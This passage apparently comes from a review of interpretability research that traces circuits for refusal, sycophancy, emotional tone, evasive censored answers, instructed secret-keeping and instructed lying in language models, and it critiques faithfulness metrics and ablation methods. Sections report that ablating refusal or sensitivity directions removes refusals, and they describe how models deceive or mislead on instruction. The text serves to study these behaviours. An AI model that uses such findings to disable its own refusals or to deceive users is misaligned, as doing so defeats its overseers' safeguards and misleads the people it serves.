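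Restoring the whole state at layer 15 necessarily recovered 100%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that copying an entire layer at every token always reproduces the full effect, because later layers receive no other input. The 94.2% is therefore a share of a known total, but it covers only the start of the reply and the loss from ablating those particular edges.

Refusal looks less compact when researchers count whole components. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks in four other models. To get nearly the full effect, they had to remove it from between a quarter and a half of the earlier blocks.

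For the transmission circuit, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu steered the model away from refusal and compared its steered and unsteered predictions on the same text, as Cheng and colleagues had done. A circuit of 8,000 edges, 4.1% of the candidates, had a faithfulness of 87.1% and a necessity of 99.7%. They also let the model write freely, which Cheng and colleagues had not done with their circuits. Steering reduced the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%, or to 9.4% when its effect could travel only through the circuit. The circuit therefore kept 93% of the effect, while a random circuit of the same size kept none.

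They also compared this two-part approach with an ordinary search from input to output. At 10,699 edges, the two-part circuit had a faithfulness of 85.6% and the ordinary one 71.1%. In free writing, the model refused 90.6% of harmful requests with only the two-part circuit intact, and 51.6% with only the ordinary one. This is good evidence that splitting the search can help, but the choice of corrupted run may have favoured the two-part search. That run differed from the clean one only in lacking the refusal direction, which suits a method that looks for a path through that direction.

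### Why sycophancy needs more than one direction

For sycophancy, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu had the model answer each question twice, once instructed to be sycophantic and once instructed not to be. They built one direction from the state at the end of the prompt and another from the average state during the answer. GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies from 0 to 100.

Steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in ratings between the two instructions, steering with the response direction closed 21.0%, and steering with both closed 74.9%. These experiments moved each direction's value by twice its average difference between the two conditions, so about a quarter of the ratings gap remained even under strong steering.

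The transmission circuit for the response direction was again small, containing 2,998 of 70,157 edges. Its faithfulness was 91.6% and its necessity was 99.7%. Full steering lowered the average rating from 80.2 to 38.7. Steering only through the circuit lowered it to 39.4, while steering only through a random circuit left it at 79.7. Blocking the circuit brought the rating back up to 80.0.

The reconstruction circuits were much larger. For the prompt direction, a connected circuit needed 16,451 edges to pass the usual 85% threshold for faithfulness. The largest circuit tested for the response direction had 14,656 edges and reached only 77.1%. The 3,000 highest-scoring edges rebuilt the response direction's value with a faithfulness of 97.9%, but they didn't form complete paths from the input. Some fed straight into the target, and edges like these can score highly even when the circuit doesn't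 show where their information comes from.

In one experiment without steering, the researchers ran the model with the sycophantic instruction on stored answers, but replaced part of its state at layer 20 with the values from the run with the opposite instruction. They measured how strongly the model preferred the sycophantic answer, using the average log-probability per token to correct for length.

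| What they replaced at layer 20 | Share of the instruction's effect removed |
|---|---|
| The response direction's value | 29.73% |
| Everything except that value | 48.51% |
| The complete state | 80.80% |

The response direction accounts for a little over a third of the complete state's effect, which is a lot for one dimension out of 3,584. The effects of the two partial replacements add up to 78.2%, close to the figure for the complete state. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up when changes are small, although Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu rightly warn against treating their percentages as shares of a whole. The complete replacement probably falls short of 100% because it changed only the tokens of the answer, so information about the sycophantic instruction could still reach later layers from the tokens of the prompt.

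The edges that matter most for the behaviour also differ from those that build the direction. When the researchers compared the two instructions directly, ablating the 50 highest-scoring edges lowered the sycophancy rating from 80.2 to 45.9, while ablating 50 random edges lowered it only to 72.0. But the 50 highest-scoring edges rebuilt only 8.7% of the difference in the direction's value.

One explanation is that the model represents sycophancy in several dimensions. Another is that the label covers several behaviours. The judge model's instructions describe sycophancy as excessive "agreement, praise, and validation", and Vennemeyer and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions for agreement and praise. A single average over these behaviours could steer all of them somewhat without explaining any of them well. Neither explanation accounts for unrequested sycophancy, since every contrast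 here depends on an explicit instruction.

### One circuit with two faithfulness scores

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also searched for a circuit from the two instructions to the model's output, without using a direction. They measured faithfulness by the log-probabilities of stored answers. The circuit's faithfulness was 16.9% with 9,776 edges and 76.8% with 99,979 edges, both below the 85% threshold.

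For the larger circuit, they also report the judge's ratings of newly written replies. The average was 80.53 in the normal sycophantic run, 22.84 with the opposite instruction, and 75.07 when only the circuit kept its normal values. Putting these ratings into the faithfulness formula gives

$$F_{\text{judge}} = \frac{75.07 - 22.84}{80.53 - 22.84} = \frac{52.23}{57.69} \approx 90.5\%$$

The circuit therefore fails the threshold on one metric and passes it on the other. A faithfulness of 76.8% would correspond to a rating of about 67, but the replies scored 8 points higher.

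Some of the gap between the ratings and the 76.8% could reflect different questions rather than different metrics. The ratings cover 64 questions. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu don't state which set the 76.8% comes from, but they report it directly after a result for the smaller circuit on 32 questions. Calculating both scores on the same 64 questions would show whether the choice of questions contributes to the gap.

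Any remaining gap would be unsurprising, since a stored answer can become less likely while the model still writes other sycophantic replies, and the judge's scale may be uneven. The two measures agree much better for the 9,776-edge circuit. With only that circuit intact, the replies scored 27.4, compared with a normal score of 82.0.

It would be misleading to call either number the circuit's faithfulness. The 90.5% is closer to what most people want to know because it is based on what the model writes, but it relies on one judge model and on replies of at most 48 tokens. The researchers also didn't test how sycophantic the replies would be with a random circuit of nearly 100,000 edges.

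### Steering a behaviour and explaining it

The 2,998-edge circuit explains how the model responds to steering, which could help a developer who wants to control the model that way. It doesn't show that the model uses the same edges when it flatters a user without steering. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a small artificial network to show that a direction can control a behaviour through a route the network never normally uses. The network has three internal units. The first responds to the input but has no connection to the output, the second is connected to the output but stays at zero for every input, and the third carries the input's effect to the output. Patching along a direction that combines the first two pushes the second away from zero, which changes the output exactly as patching the third would.

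Something similar may happen in real language models. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Llama to translate from English to Spanish and Qwen to put verbs into the past tense. They gave the models scrambled examples of the task, then added a steering vector at one layer. In Llama, this achieved 82% of the effect of copying in the states of a correct run at that layer and every later one. In Qwen, it achieved 54%.

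Copying the model's normal state into that layer had almost no effect in either model, which suggests that steering doesn't work by recreating that state. The steering vectors were 26 times as long as the typical natural difference in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen, and they stopped working when Shih and colleagues shortened them to natural size. The researchers chose these two cases because steering worked well in them, and they intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so the normal state might be at other tokens. The sycophancy experiments moved the direction's value by only twice the natural gap, so the objection about size applies much less to them.

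It is also unclear how specific a transmission circuit is to its trait. Cheng and colleagues found that fairly different refusal directions at the same layer acted through largely the same edges. In Shih and colleagues' experiments with Qwen, a vector built for a different task moved the answer about as much as the correct vector did, although in Llama only the correct vector worked. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared their circuits with random edges but kept the direction fixed. Sending an unrelated direction, such as one for humour, through the sycophancy circuit would be a useful further test. If the circuit carried that direction equally well, its edges would be general connections between layer 20 and the output.

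Steering is also weak evidence of location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, revisited a known result in which editing 16 attention heads made a model more truthful. Editing random heads had worked much less well, which suggested that the 16 heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the edit for each set of heads, random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones. They also tried editing one head at a time, and for 5 of 24 heads picked at random, this was as effective as retraining the whole model.

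A larger effect does not make the evidence stronger. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied a method that trains a direction to have the desired effect when patched. In a small Qwen model, they patched the state just before the output. Patching only along the trained direction changed the answer three times as much as patching the complete state. Part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole when the rest pushes the answer the other way. Changing only the training objective removed most of the excess, so the excess came largely from the training method. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every such effect with the effect of patching the complete state at the same place, as Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did for sycophancy.

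Steering can also have little visible effect when a model already shows the behaviour all the time. Zeng and colleagues found that both of their models already scored highly on all nine agent-related traits, such as being resourceful, and that adding the corresponding directions barely raised the scores. The directions might still matter, since scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise. Courtesy is probably also a default in most assistants. To test whether a courtesy direction contributes to it, researchers would have to remove the direction's normal value and see whether the model becomes ruder.

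## Studies of tone, evasiveness and deception that rely on a rater

A rater has to read a model's replies to tell whether they have become ruder. In research on tone, evasiveness and deception, the rater is usually a judge model, and people sometimes check a sample of its ratings. The question given to the judge matters, and so does which experiments it scored, because some studies use ratings for their main result but choose and test the components using a measurement of the model's internals.

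### Emotional tone

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for circuits behind anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in Llama 3.2 3B. They had GPT-4o-mini write 160 neutral everyday scenarios, such as submitting a weekly report, and give each one a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. They instructed it to avoid explicit emotion words in the resulting 480 event descriptions. Llama then responded to each description six times, once per emotion, with an instruction such as "Always reply in anger", so that the researchers could compare the emotions on the same event.

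They took the internal states from the last token before the reply. For each event, they subtracted the average state over the six runs from the state in each run, which removes most of what the event itself contributes. They then averaged the results over all events to get one trait direction per emotion at each layer.

They ranked MLP neurons by how strongly each one pushes the residual stream along the emotion's direction. They also zeroed one attention head at a time and measured how far the value along that direction fell.

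They tested the highest-ranked components on 480 new descriptions. Zeroing the top two to four neurons in every layer lowered the emotion's value sharply, and zeroing many more had comparatively little further effect. In another test, they left out the emotional instruction and added the emotion's typical activation pattern to the top neurons or heads, which raised the value. Random components had almost no effect in either test.

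However, both tests measured only the value along the direction. The researchers had chosen neurons that push along it, so removing those neurons was bound to lower the value somewhat. The tests don't show whether the replies would have sounded less angry.

Wang and colleagues assembled a circuit of 560 neurons and heads for each emotion. They used ratings only when they tried to change Llama's replies with these circuits. They removed the emotional instruction, added the activation pattern to the whole circuit, and asked GPT-4o-mini to "decide if the text's STYLE matches the target emotion", answering 0 or 1. It judged that 99.65% of the 2,880 replies matched. Nine of the 10 failures were for anger.

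The researchers say they checked the judge's ratings by hand but give no agreement figure. The prompt also makes the test fairly easy, because it names the target emotion instead of asking which emotion the reply expresses. A reply that is both angry and disgusted could pass the test for either emotion. The yes-or-no answer doesn't measure intensity, so mild annoyance and fury both count as 1. Some ordinary replies would probably also pass, especially for happiness after good news, so the judge's acceptance rate without intervention would be a useful comparison.

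The more serious problem is that the experiment shows the circuit can produce an emotion but doesn't test whether the circuit is faithful. Adding a strong signal at 560 places steers the model, and steering may not follow the model's normal route to anger. For a circuit-only test, the researchers would have to instruct the model to be angry, keep the circuit's normal values, replace everything else with values from a run without that instruction, and have the judge rate the replies. The 99.65% also can't be compared with rated replies from random components, because the random controls used the internal value instead of the judge's ratings.

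The results were much weaker in Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the percentage of replies that the judge accepted. The "steering" columns come from ordinary steering with the emotion's direction. The "circuit" columns come from adding the activation pattern to the selected components, with the strength doubled in Qwen.

| Emotion | Llama, steering | Llama, circuit | Qwen, steering | Qwen, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
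| Anger | 93.3 | 98.1 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 96.0 | 100 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| Happiness | 99.6 | 99.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Fear | 96.9 | 100 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Surprise | 67.7 | 100 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
| Disgust | 93.8 | 100 | 3.7 | 100 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's safety training makes it resist negative emotions. That may be part of the explanation, but disgust is also a negative emotion, and the circuit produced it every time.

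Success in Qwen also depended on the event. The judge accepted 95.6% of the sad replies to bad outcomes but only 31.9% of those to good outcomes. It may be harder to make a model sound sad about good news, or the judge may have considered content despite instructions to consider only tone. Human ratings could help distinguish these explanations.

The head rankings were less reliable in Qwen as well. For five of the six emotions, zeroing one random head per layer lowered the emotion's value more than zeroing the top-ranked head did. The neurons did much better than random ones in both models.

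The study supports a claim about expressing emotion, rather than recognising it or having an event trigger it, because the judge rated the model's own writing. But the directions come from runs in which an explicit instruction named the emotion. A simple classifier could already separate the six emotions after the first layer, probably by using words such as "anger" in the instruction. Different components could matter when bad news alone makes a reply sound sad.

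### Emotions in stories

In 2026 Anthropic published a larger study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, by Sofroniew and colleagues. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes their method and repeats part of the study on Gemma 2 27B. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Sofroniew and colleagues then averaged Claude's internal state over each story from the fiftieth token on. To get each emotion's vector, they subtracted the average for all stories from the average for that emotion's stories, and removed some directions that also vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.

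The way the vectors relate to one another resembles the way people relate emotions. The vectors differ most along an axis that corresponds to pleasantness, which had a correlation of 0.81 with earlier human ratings of emotion words. The next axis corresponds to arousal, or how excited rather than calm an emotion is, and had a correlation of 0.66. This is evidence of convergent validity, which the emotion circuits in Llama lack. But people rated words such as "afraid", so their ratings can't show whether a particular reply sounds afraid.

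Sofroniew and colleagues also report "manual inspection" of 300 stories to check that they depict the right emotions, but they don't give the number of readers or an agreement figure. Hollowell generated a new set of stories with the same model and prompts, read 300 of them without a second reader, and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. In one of the two failures, a character who should have been perplexed came across as guilty.

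In Gemma the correlation was 0.72 for pleasantness and 0.67 for arousal. The arousal result held only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. Part of the structure comes from the vocabulary alone, since pleasantness already had a correlation of 0.48 in the model's fixed word representations, before any layer had processed their context.

Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors mainly support a claim about recognising emotions in text, whereas the emotion circuits in Llama concern tone regardless of content. The two studies therefore use "emotion" for different constructs, since a story about grief can be calm in tone. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that steering with the vectors can make Claude misbehave, but a vector doesn't show which components build it or carry its effect.

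### Evasive answers in place of refusals

Refusals are easy to count, but a model can also avoid a question by answering it misleadingly. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked nine open models from five developers questions that are politically sensitive in China, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square. Each of the 32 English questions had a similarly structured Western counterpart, such as one about the Kent State shootings. Another 16 questions were in Chinese.

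Gemini 2.5 Flash rated all 720 replies from 1 (a neutral, factual answer) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts), with 0 for a refusal. The table shows the results for the Qwen models on the Chinese questions.

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average rating of other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
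| Qwen3.5 4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Gemini rated the newest models as the most censored, but a test that only counted refusals would rank them as the least censored. They scored about 1 on the Western questions, so they don't answer every political question this way.

Sixteen questions is a small sample, though. In a separate comparison of 46 models, Frank found that with 8 questions, one DeepSeek model seemed to censor Chinese topics 75 percentage points more often than Western ones, but the difference vanished with 32. He also hasn't validated the top ratings against human labels, and he treats the scores as rankings rather than exact measurements.

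Two people labelled 128 Chinese-language replies from four of the models. A reply could have more than one label.

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

The raters agreed perfectly on refusal, but refusal was rare in these models. Evasion was much more common and harder to label, with agreement of only 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

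For all four models, linear classifiers trained on the model's internal states nevertheless distinguished sensitive questions from ordinary ones with 94 to 99% accuracy, even on topics that were not in the training data. (Accuracy on the training questions is uninformative here, because with so few examples a classifier reached 100% even on randomly shuffled labels.) Recognising a sensitive topic therefore doesn't determine whether a model evades, refuses or answers.

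Frank also computed a direction for political sensitivity and removed it from four models. Refusals disappeared, and he reports that three of the models then gave accurate answers. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, often got the facts wrong and sometimes described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen.

In the human-labelled samples from the three successful models, 15 of 32 replies were accurate before the change and 17 of 32 afterwards, while evasive replies fell from 6 to 4. Raters agreed closely on evasion this time (0.93), so disagreement can't explain why the change was so small. The direction clearly affects refusal, but there is little evidence here that it controls evasion.

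Frank describes censorship as three stages: the model detects a topic, routes it to a type of response, and writes the response. He calls this a descriptive framework rather than a circuit. The study compares types of response across prompts on different topics, so it is evidence about what triggers censored answers. It doesn't show which components connect a topic to a type of response.

### The components between the topic and the refusal

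*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), published a month later, looked for those components in Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B. The contrast for Qwen was 120 pairs of questions, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the same question about the Berlin Wall. The other two models received harmful requests paired with harmless ones.

In the search, Frank stored the model's answer to the ordinary question in each pair and measured how much less likely that answer became after the sensitive question. He then swapped the output of one attention head between the two runs to see how much of this gap the head accounted for.

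Of the ten heads he tested this way in Qwen, one about halfway through the model stood out. Setting it to its ordinary value during the sensitive run closed 1.13% of the gap, and the opposite swap opened 0.34% of it. Frank calls this head a gate because switching it off weakened the push towards refusal from five of the six later heads he examined, which he calls amplifiers. The other two models had similar gates elsewhere, and switching them off weakened three of five later heads in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

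Ranking heads by their direct effect on the output would have missed the gate head in Qwen, which ranked 292nd out of 1,152 because it affects the output mainly through later components.

The likelihood measure has the same weakness as other methods that score stored answers. Even in a model with no censorship, an answer about the Berlin Wall would be unlikely after a question about Tiananmen, so the gate might represent the topic of the question rather than a decision to refuse. On sensitive questions, the gate attends mostly to the politically relevant word, which fits both explanations.

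The test on later heads is better evidence, because it measures how strongly they push the output towards refusal words and away from the ordinary answer. In a small check on 20 pairs, switching off the gate weakened this push by 10.5%, compared with an average of 3.9% for random heads at similar depths.

By majority vote, three judge models found that Qwen refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive questions, 8 of them about Tiananmen. In another run, an automated check also found 9 refusals among 120 replies, while two human readers counted 22 and 44. Any result about refusal on these questions therefore depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between refusing and evading.

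Frank tested behaviour by giving Phi-4-mini harmful requests and collecting 33 replies in each condition. Two people who did not know the condition labelled each reply as a refusal or not, with an agreement of 0.948. The model refused 33 times normally, 32 times with the gate switched off, and 8 times with ten heads across several layers switched off. In Gemma, intervening on a larger set of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, according to an automated check. The ten heads clearly affect refusal in Phi, but the evidence for a single gate comes almost entirely from internal measurements.

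Frank traces part of the path by which a sensitive topic or harmful request triggers refusal, but doesn't locate a mechanism for evasion. Three judge models sorted replies into six categories, including evasion and misleading answers, but all three agreed on only 45% of the replies whose majority label was "steered". Frank treats these finer categories as exploratory.

A model that refuses a request may lack the answer or be withholding it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for a real private individual's. Each was paired with a similar prompt that the model could properly answer.

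In six models, the directions for safety refusals and for refusals due to lack of knowledge were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they matched best. The differences were clearer in later layers. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected refusals for lack of knowledge with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on refusals for lack of knowledge detected safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy. A circuit traced to the shared direction might therefore explain why a model declines without showing whether it is hiding anything.

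Son and colleagues used automated checks and had people verify a random sample of the prompts. They kept a set only if all six models refused both problem prompts and answered both counterparts. This filter makes the comparison cleaner, but it excludes half-answers and changes of subject, the typical forms of evasion. They also took their measurements at the end of the prompt, so the results concern what triggers a refusal, not how the model words it.

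### Keeping secrets and telling lies

A study of deception can avoid a rater if there is a fixed secret to look for. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, gave Qwen3 4B a random string of characters in each of 100 prompts and told it to keep the string hidden. The user then asked for the string. A reply counted as deceptive if the string was missing and as non-deceptive otherwise.

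People can agree that a string is missing from a reply and still disagree about whether leaving it out is deception. Lim and colleagues define deception as deliberately withholding available information because of an explicit instruction. By that definition, a model that says "I can't share that" is deceptive even though it misleads nobody, so "confidentiality" would be a better name for what they measured.

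They used transcoder features, as Palit and colleagues did in tracing toxicity. Starting from words such as "hidden" in the prompt, they followed the connections between features by hand to the output. They kept features that seemed related to secrecy and that, when steered, changed whether the model revealed a string. This gave 112 features, and they studied the ten that occurred most often, each in 55 to 95% of the prompts.

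Steering these ten features downwards made the model reveal every string it had been withholding. Steering them upwards made it withhold 21% of the strings it had revealed, but also reveal 50% of those it had withheld. This last result suggests that the features don't simply produce secrecy.

The size of the changes may be the cause. Lim and colleagues tried only one strength, adding or subtracting five times a feature's normal activation, so a feature with a value of 1 went to 6 or −4. Subtracting this much does far more than switch a feature off, and the model may never produce such values itself.

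They compared the ten features with 100 random groups of ten from the other 102, and reported that the chosen ten did significantly better in both directions. This is a fairly demanding control, because every feature in the comparison had already changed at least one reply. But they picked the ten most common features using the same 100 prompts they tested them on.

Two of the ten features fed into many more of the others than the rest did. Lim and colleagues labelled them "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". Steering only these two downwards exposed all the withheld strings, compared with 45.8% on average for pairs drawn from the other eight. The circuit's connections therefore helped predict which features would have a large effect, which is useful even if the name "deception" is wrong. Because the search started from the words that demand secrecy, the circuit describes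 how an instruction triggers withholding, but not how a model would come to deceive someone without being told to.

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) studied false statements rather than withheld ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" Because the correct answers are known, they could start with a simple measure, the probability that the model answers wrongly when told to lie.

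That measure works poorly when researchers disable parts of the model, since a damaged model may produce nonsense, which is wrong but isn't a lie. Huan and colleagues therefore scored replies on a ten-point scale, with 9 for a convincing lie, 6 for a less convincing one, 3 for gibberish and 0 for the truth. A rater has to judge how convincing a lie is, but Huan and colleagues report that in the clearest cases nearly all replies scored 9 or 0. Averages between these values are harder to interpret, because an average of 3 could mean constant gibberish or a mixture of lies and true answers.

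Much of the computation for lying seems to happen at the formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply. Around layer 10, these tokens attend to the subject of the question, such as "Australia". In the next two layers or so, they attend to the instruction to lie. The last token before the reply then reads the combined information at about layer 13. Huan and colleagues found that blocking these steps made the model worse at lying, and they didn't find the same pattern when the model told the truth.

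They then searched for the heads whose removal reduced lying the most. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero lowered the rate of wrong answers to about what it was without an instruction to lie. They tested this on questions where the model normally knew the answer and lied almost perfectly when told to.

The result concerns telling lies on instruction. It is better evidence than steering alone because removing the heads stopped a behaviour the model was already showing. But heads that carry the instruction to lie might also carry other unusual instructions, such as answering in rhyme. Testing the same 12 heads on such instructions would show whether they are specific to lying or are used for following instructions in general.

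Longer answers again need a reader to judge them. In one example, the model described Jeff Bezos as a cook from New Orleans, but with 20 attention heads set to zero it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon. Most real deception is less obvious. A reply can mislead through emphasis or omission even when every sentence is true, and checking it against a list of correct answers won't reveal the deception.

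### Manipulation and persuasion

No published study appears to trace a circuit for manipulation in a model's own writing. The closest work on components is about models that are the target of persuasion.

Sun and colleagues tested persuasion with passages that argue for a wrong answer by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. In the comparison prompts, a neutral sentence replaced the passage. The attention heads they call "decision heads" copy whichever option they attend to. When persuasion worked, the output of the main decision head in Llama jumped from the pattern for the correct option to the pattern for the wrong one, with little in between. The questions had correct answers, so the study didn't need a rater.

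This is a circuit for how a persuasive passage triggers a wrong answer. It may not be specific to persuasion, because the earlier heads respond to keywords such as "Nigeria", the wrong answer in one example. Unless the neutral sentence also names the wrong answer, the comparison can't rule out that just mentioning Nigeria has some of the same effect as arguing for it. The components that lead a model to accept an argument also may not be the ones that produce manipulative arguments.

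*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) trained linear classifiers on the internal states of Llama 3.2 3B as it processed dialogues. The classifiers estimated whether one speaker had persuaded the other, what kind of appeal the persuader used, and some of the listener's personality traits. One set of test dialogues came from people trying to persuade others to donate to charity.

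The outcome of those dialogues was clear, because the records show who decided to donate. For dialogues between models, Jaipersaud and colleagues relied on GPT-4's labels, which agreed well with a manual check of 50 examples, at 0.80. But agreement between GPT-4 and a human annotator was only 0.33 when they sorted appeals into logical, emotional and credibility-based types. The researchers then compared the classifier with GPT-4's labels, so a good score partly reflects agreement with GPT-4.

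The classifiers also made mistakes. In one conversation, the estimated chance of persuasion correctly fell when the listener refused to donate, but rose again when the speakers wished each other a nice day, apparently because the classifier treated friendliness as a sign of persuasion. The researchers didn't intervene on the model, so their results show that its internal state contains information about persuasion, but not that the model uses it.

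Someone can persuade without manipulating, for example by giving accurate reasons to donate. Inventing a dying child to make the donor feel guilty would be manipulation. In their work on lying, Huan and colleagues came closer to studying manipulation by having a model play a salesperson who might mislead customers, but in that experiment they steered the model along directions for honesty and didn't trace a circuit for the sales tactics.

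To find a circuit for manipulation, researchers could have a model argue for the same conclusion fairly in one run and unfairly in another, keeping length and topic as similar as possible. Readers would then have to judge which arguments were unfair. This is probably harder than naming the type of appeal, where agreement was already poor.

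## Checking faithfulness and completeness without a reference circuit

If researchers ran that experiment on manipulation, they would have no known circuit to compare their result with. They could still measure how the model's arguments change when they keep only the circuit they found, remove it, or replace it with random edges. However, a wrong or incomplete circuit can pass all of these tests.

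### When the faithfulness ratio breaks down

Faithfulness divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, so a small gap makes it unreliable. Suppose a judge model rates courtesy from 0 to 100, and an instruction to be courteous raises the average only from 58 to 62. With only the circuit intact, the replies average 60, give or take 3 points. Then

$$F = \frac{60-58}{62-58} = 50\%, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{3}{62-58} = 75 \text{ percentage points}$$

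The true faithfulness could be anywhere from −25% to 125%. If the instruction raised the average from 20 to 90 instead, the same 3-point error would shift F by only about 4 percentage points. This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats the clean and corrupted averages as exact. If they were also uncertain by 3 points each, the gap of 4 might be zero, which would make F meaningless.

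*Query Circuits* gives examples of this from multiple-choice questions, where the metric is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the others. On one question, the model scored −0.04 on the original and −0.16 on the corrupted version, and the circuit scored 0.10, so the faithfulness was 215%. On another, the model scored 0.96 on the original and 0.53 on the corrupted version, and the circuit scored −0.13, so the faithfulness was −157%.

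The paper proposes a bounded alternative, normalized deviation faithfulness:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{circuit only})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

Both circuits score zero on this measure, which penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. Noise still affects the score, however. In the weak courtesy example, a circuit average of 60 gives 50%, but 63 would give 75% and 57 would give zero.

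An extreme ratio isn't good evidence against a circuit either. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject–verb agreement task. For one prompt, faithfulness differed from the ideal value of 1 by as much as 20. Such values mostly came from prompts where the clean and corrupted scores were nearly equal, even though the raw difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Researchers should therefore report the raw scores and check the gap between the clean and corrupted scores before searching for a circuit. With an error of 3 points, a gap of at least 30 points keeps the error in F to 10 percentage points or less.

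Faithfulness can also exceed 100% when nothing is wrong with the contrast, often because the circuit omits components that work against the behaviour. GPT-2 small has "negative name mover" heads, which lower the logits of the names they attend to, so a circuit without them can favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. A courtesy circuit might likewise omit whatever keeps the model from gushing. If the circuit's replies scored 98, the full model's 90 and the corrupted ones 20, its faithfulness would be 111%. That is worse than 100%, because the circuit doesn't explain what limits the model's courtesy. Capping such scores at 100% would hide the problem, so Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu are right to leave theirs uncapped.

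A faithfulness near 100% can hide large differences between a circuit and the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) retested the hand-found circuit for indirect objects and measured a faithfulness of 95.6%. The circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The model's errors tend to be close calls, which any disturbance could flip, but the circuit still matched them less often than it matched equally close correct answers. The original circuit had left out heads that help determine the model's answers. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 points.

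A model may give curt replies to some prompts despite an instruction to be courteous. Courtesy has no crisp ground truth, so these exceptions don't count as errors, but a circuit that explains the model's courtesy should also produce curt replies to the same prompts.

### What replaces the rest of the model

A "circuit only" run still needs values for everything outside the circuit. Zero ablation sets them to zero, mean ablation uses their average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation takes them from a run on another prompt, as activation patching does.

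*Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much the ablation method affects the results. The original 87% for the indirect object circuit came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the values on individual edges, which fits the published description of the circuit better, the score rose to nearly 150%. For a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays, switching from mean to resample ablation reduced accuracy to zero. Averages contain little information about any one sport, but values from another athlete push the model towards the wrong sport.

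They also found that the order of averaging changes the faithfulness score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 10 and 1, and the circuit's are 9 and 0.1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 83%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt (90% and 10%) gives 50%.

Miller and colleagues concluded that the type of ablation partly defines the task. With zero ablation, a circuit for indirect objects has to include the parts that detect that a name should come next. If activations are instead replaced with averages over similar sentences, the averages already contain that information, so the circuit needs only the parts that determine which name. For courtesy, averages over ordinary assistant replies would contain the assistant's usual politeness, so the circuit could omit whatever produces it. Values from a curt run would push the output towards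 curtness, and the circuit would have to counteract them.

The choice of ablation method can also decide whether a circuit passes the usual 85% threshold. In the same study by Zhang and colleagues, the hand-found circuit scored 95.6% with mean ablation, 64.4% with resample ablation, and 90.6% with replacement values optimised to match the model's output.

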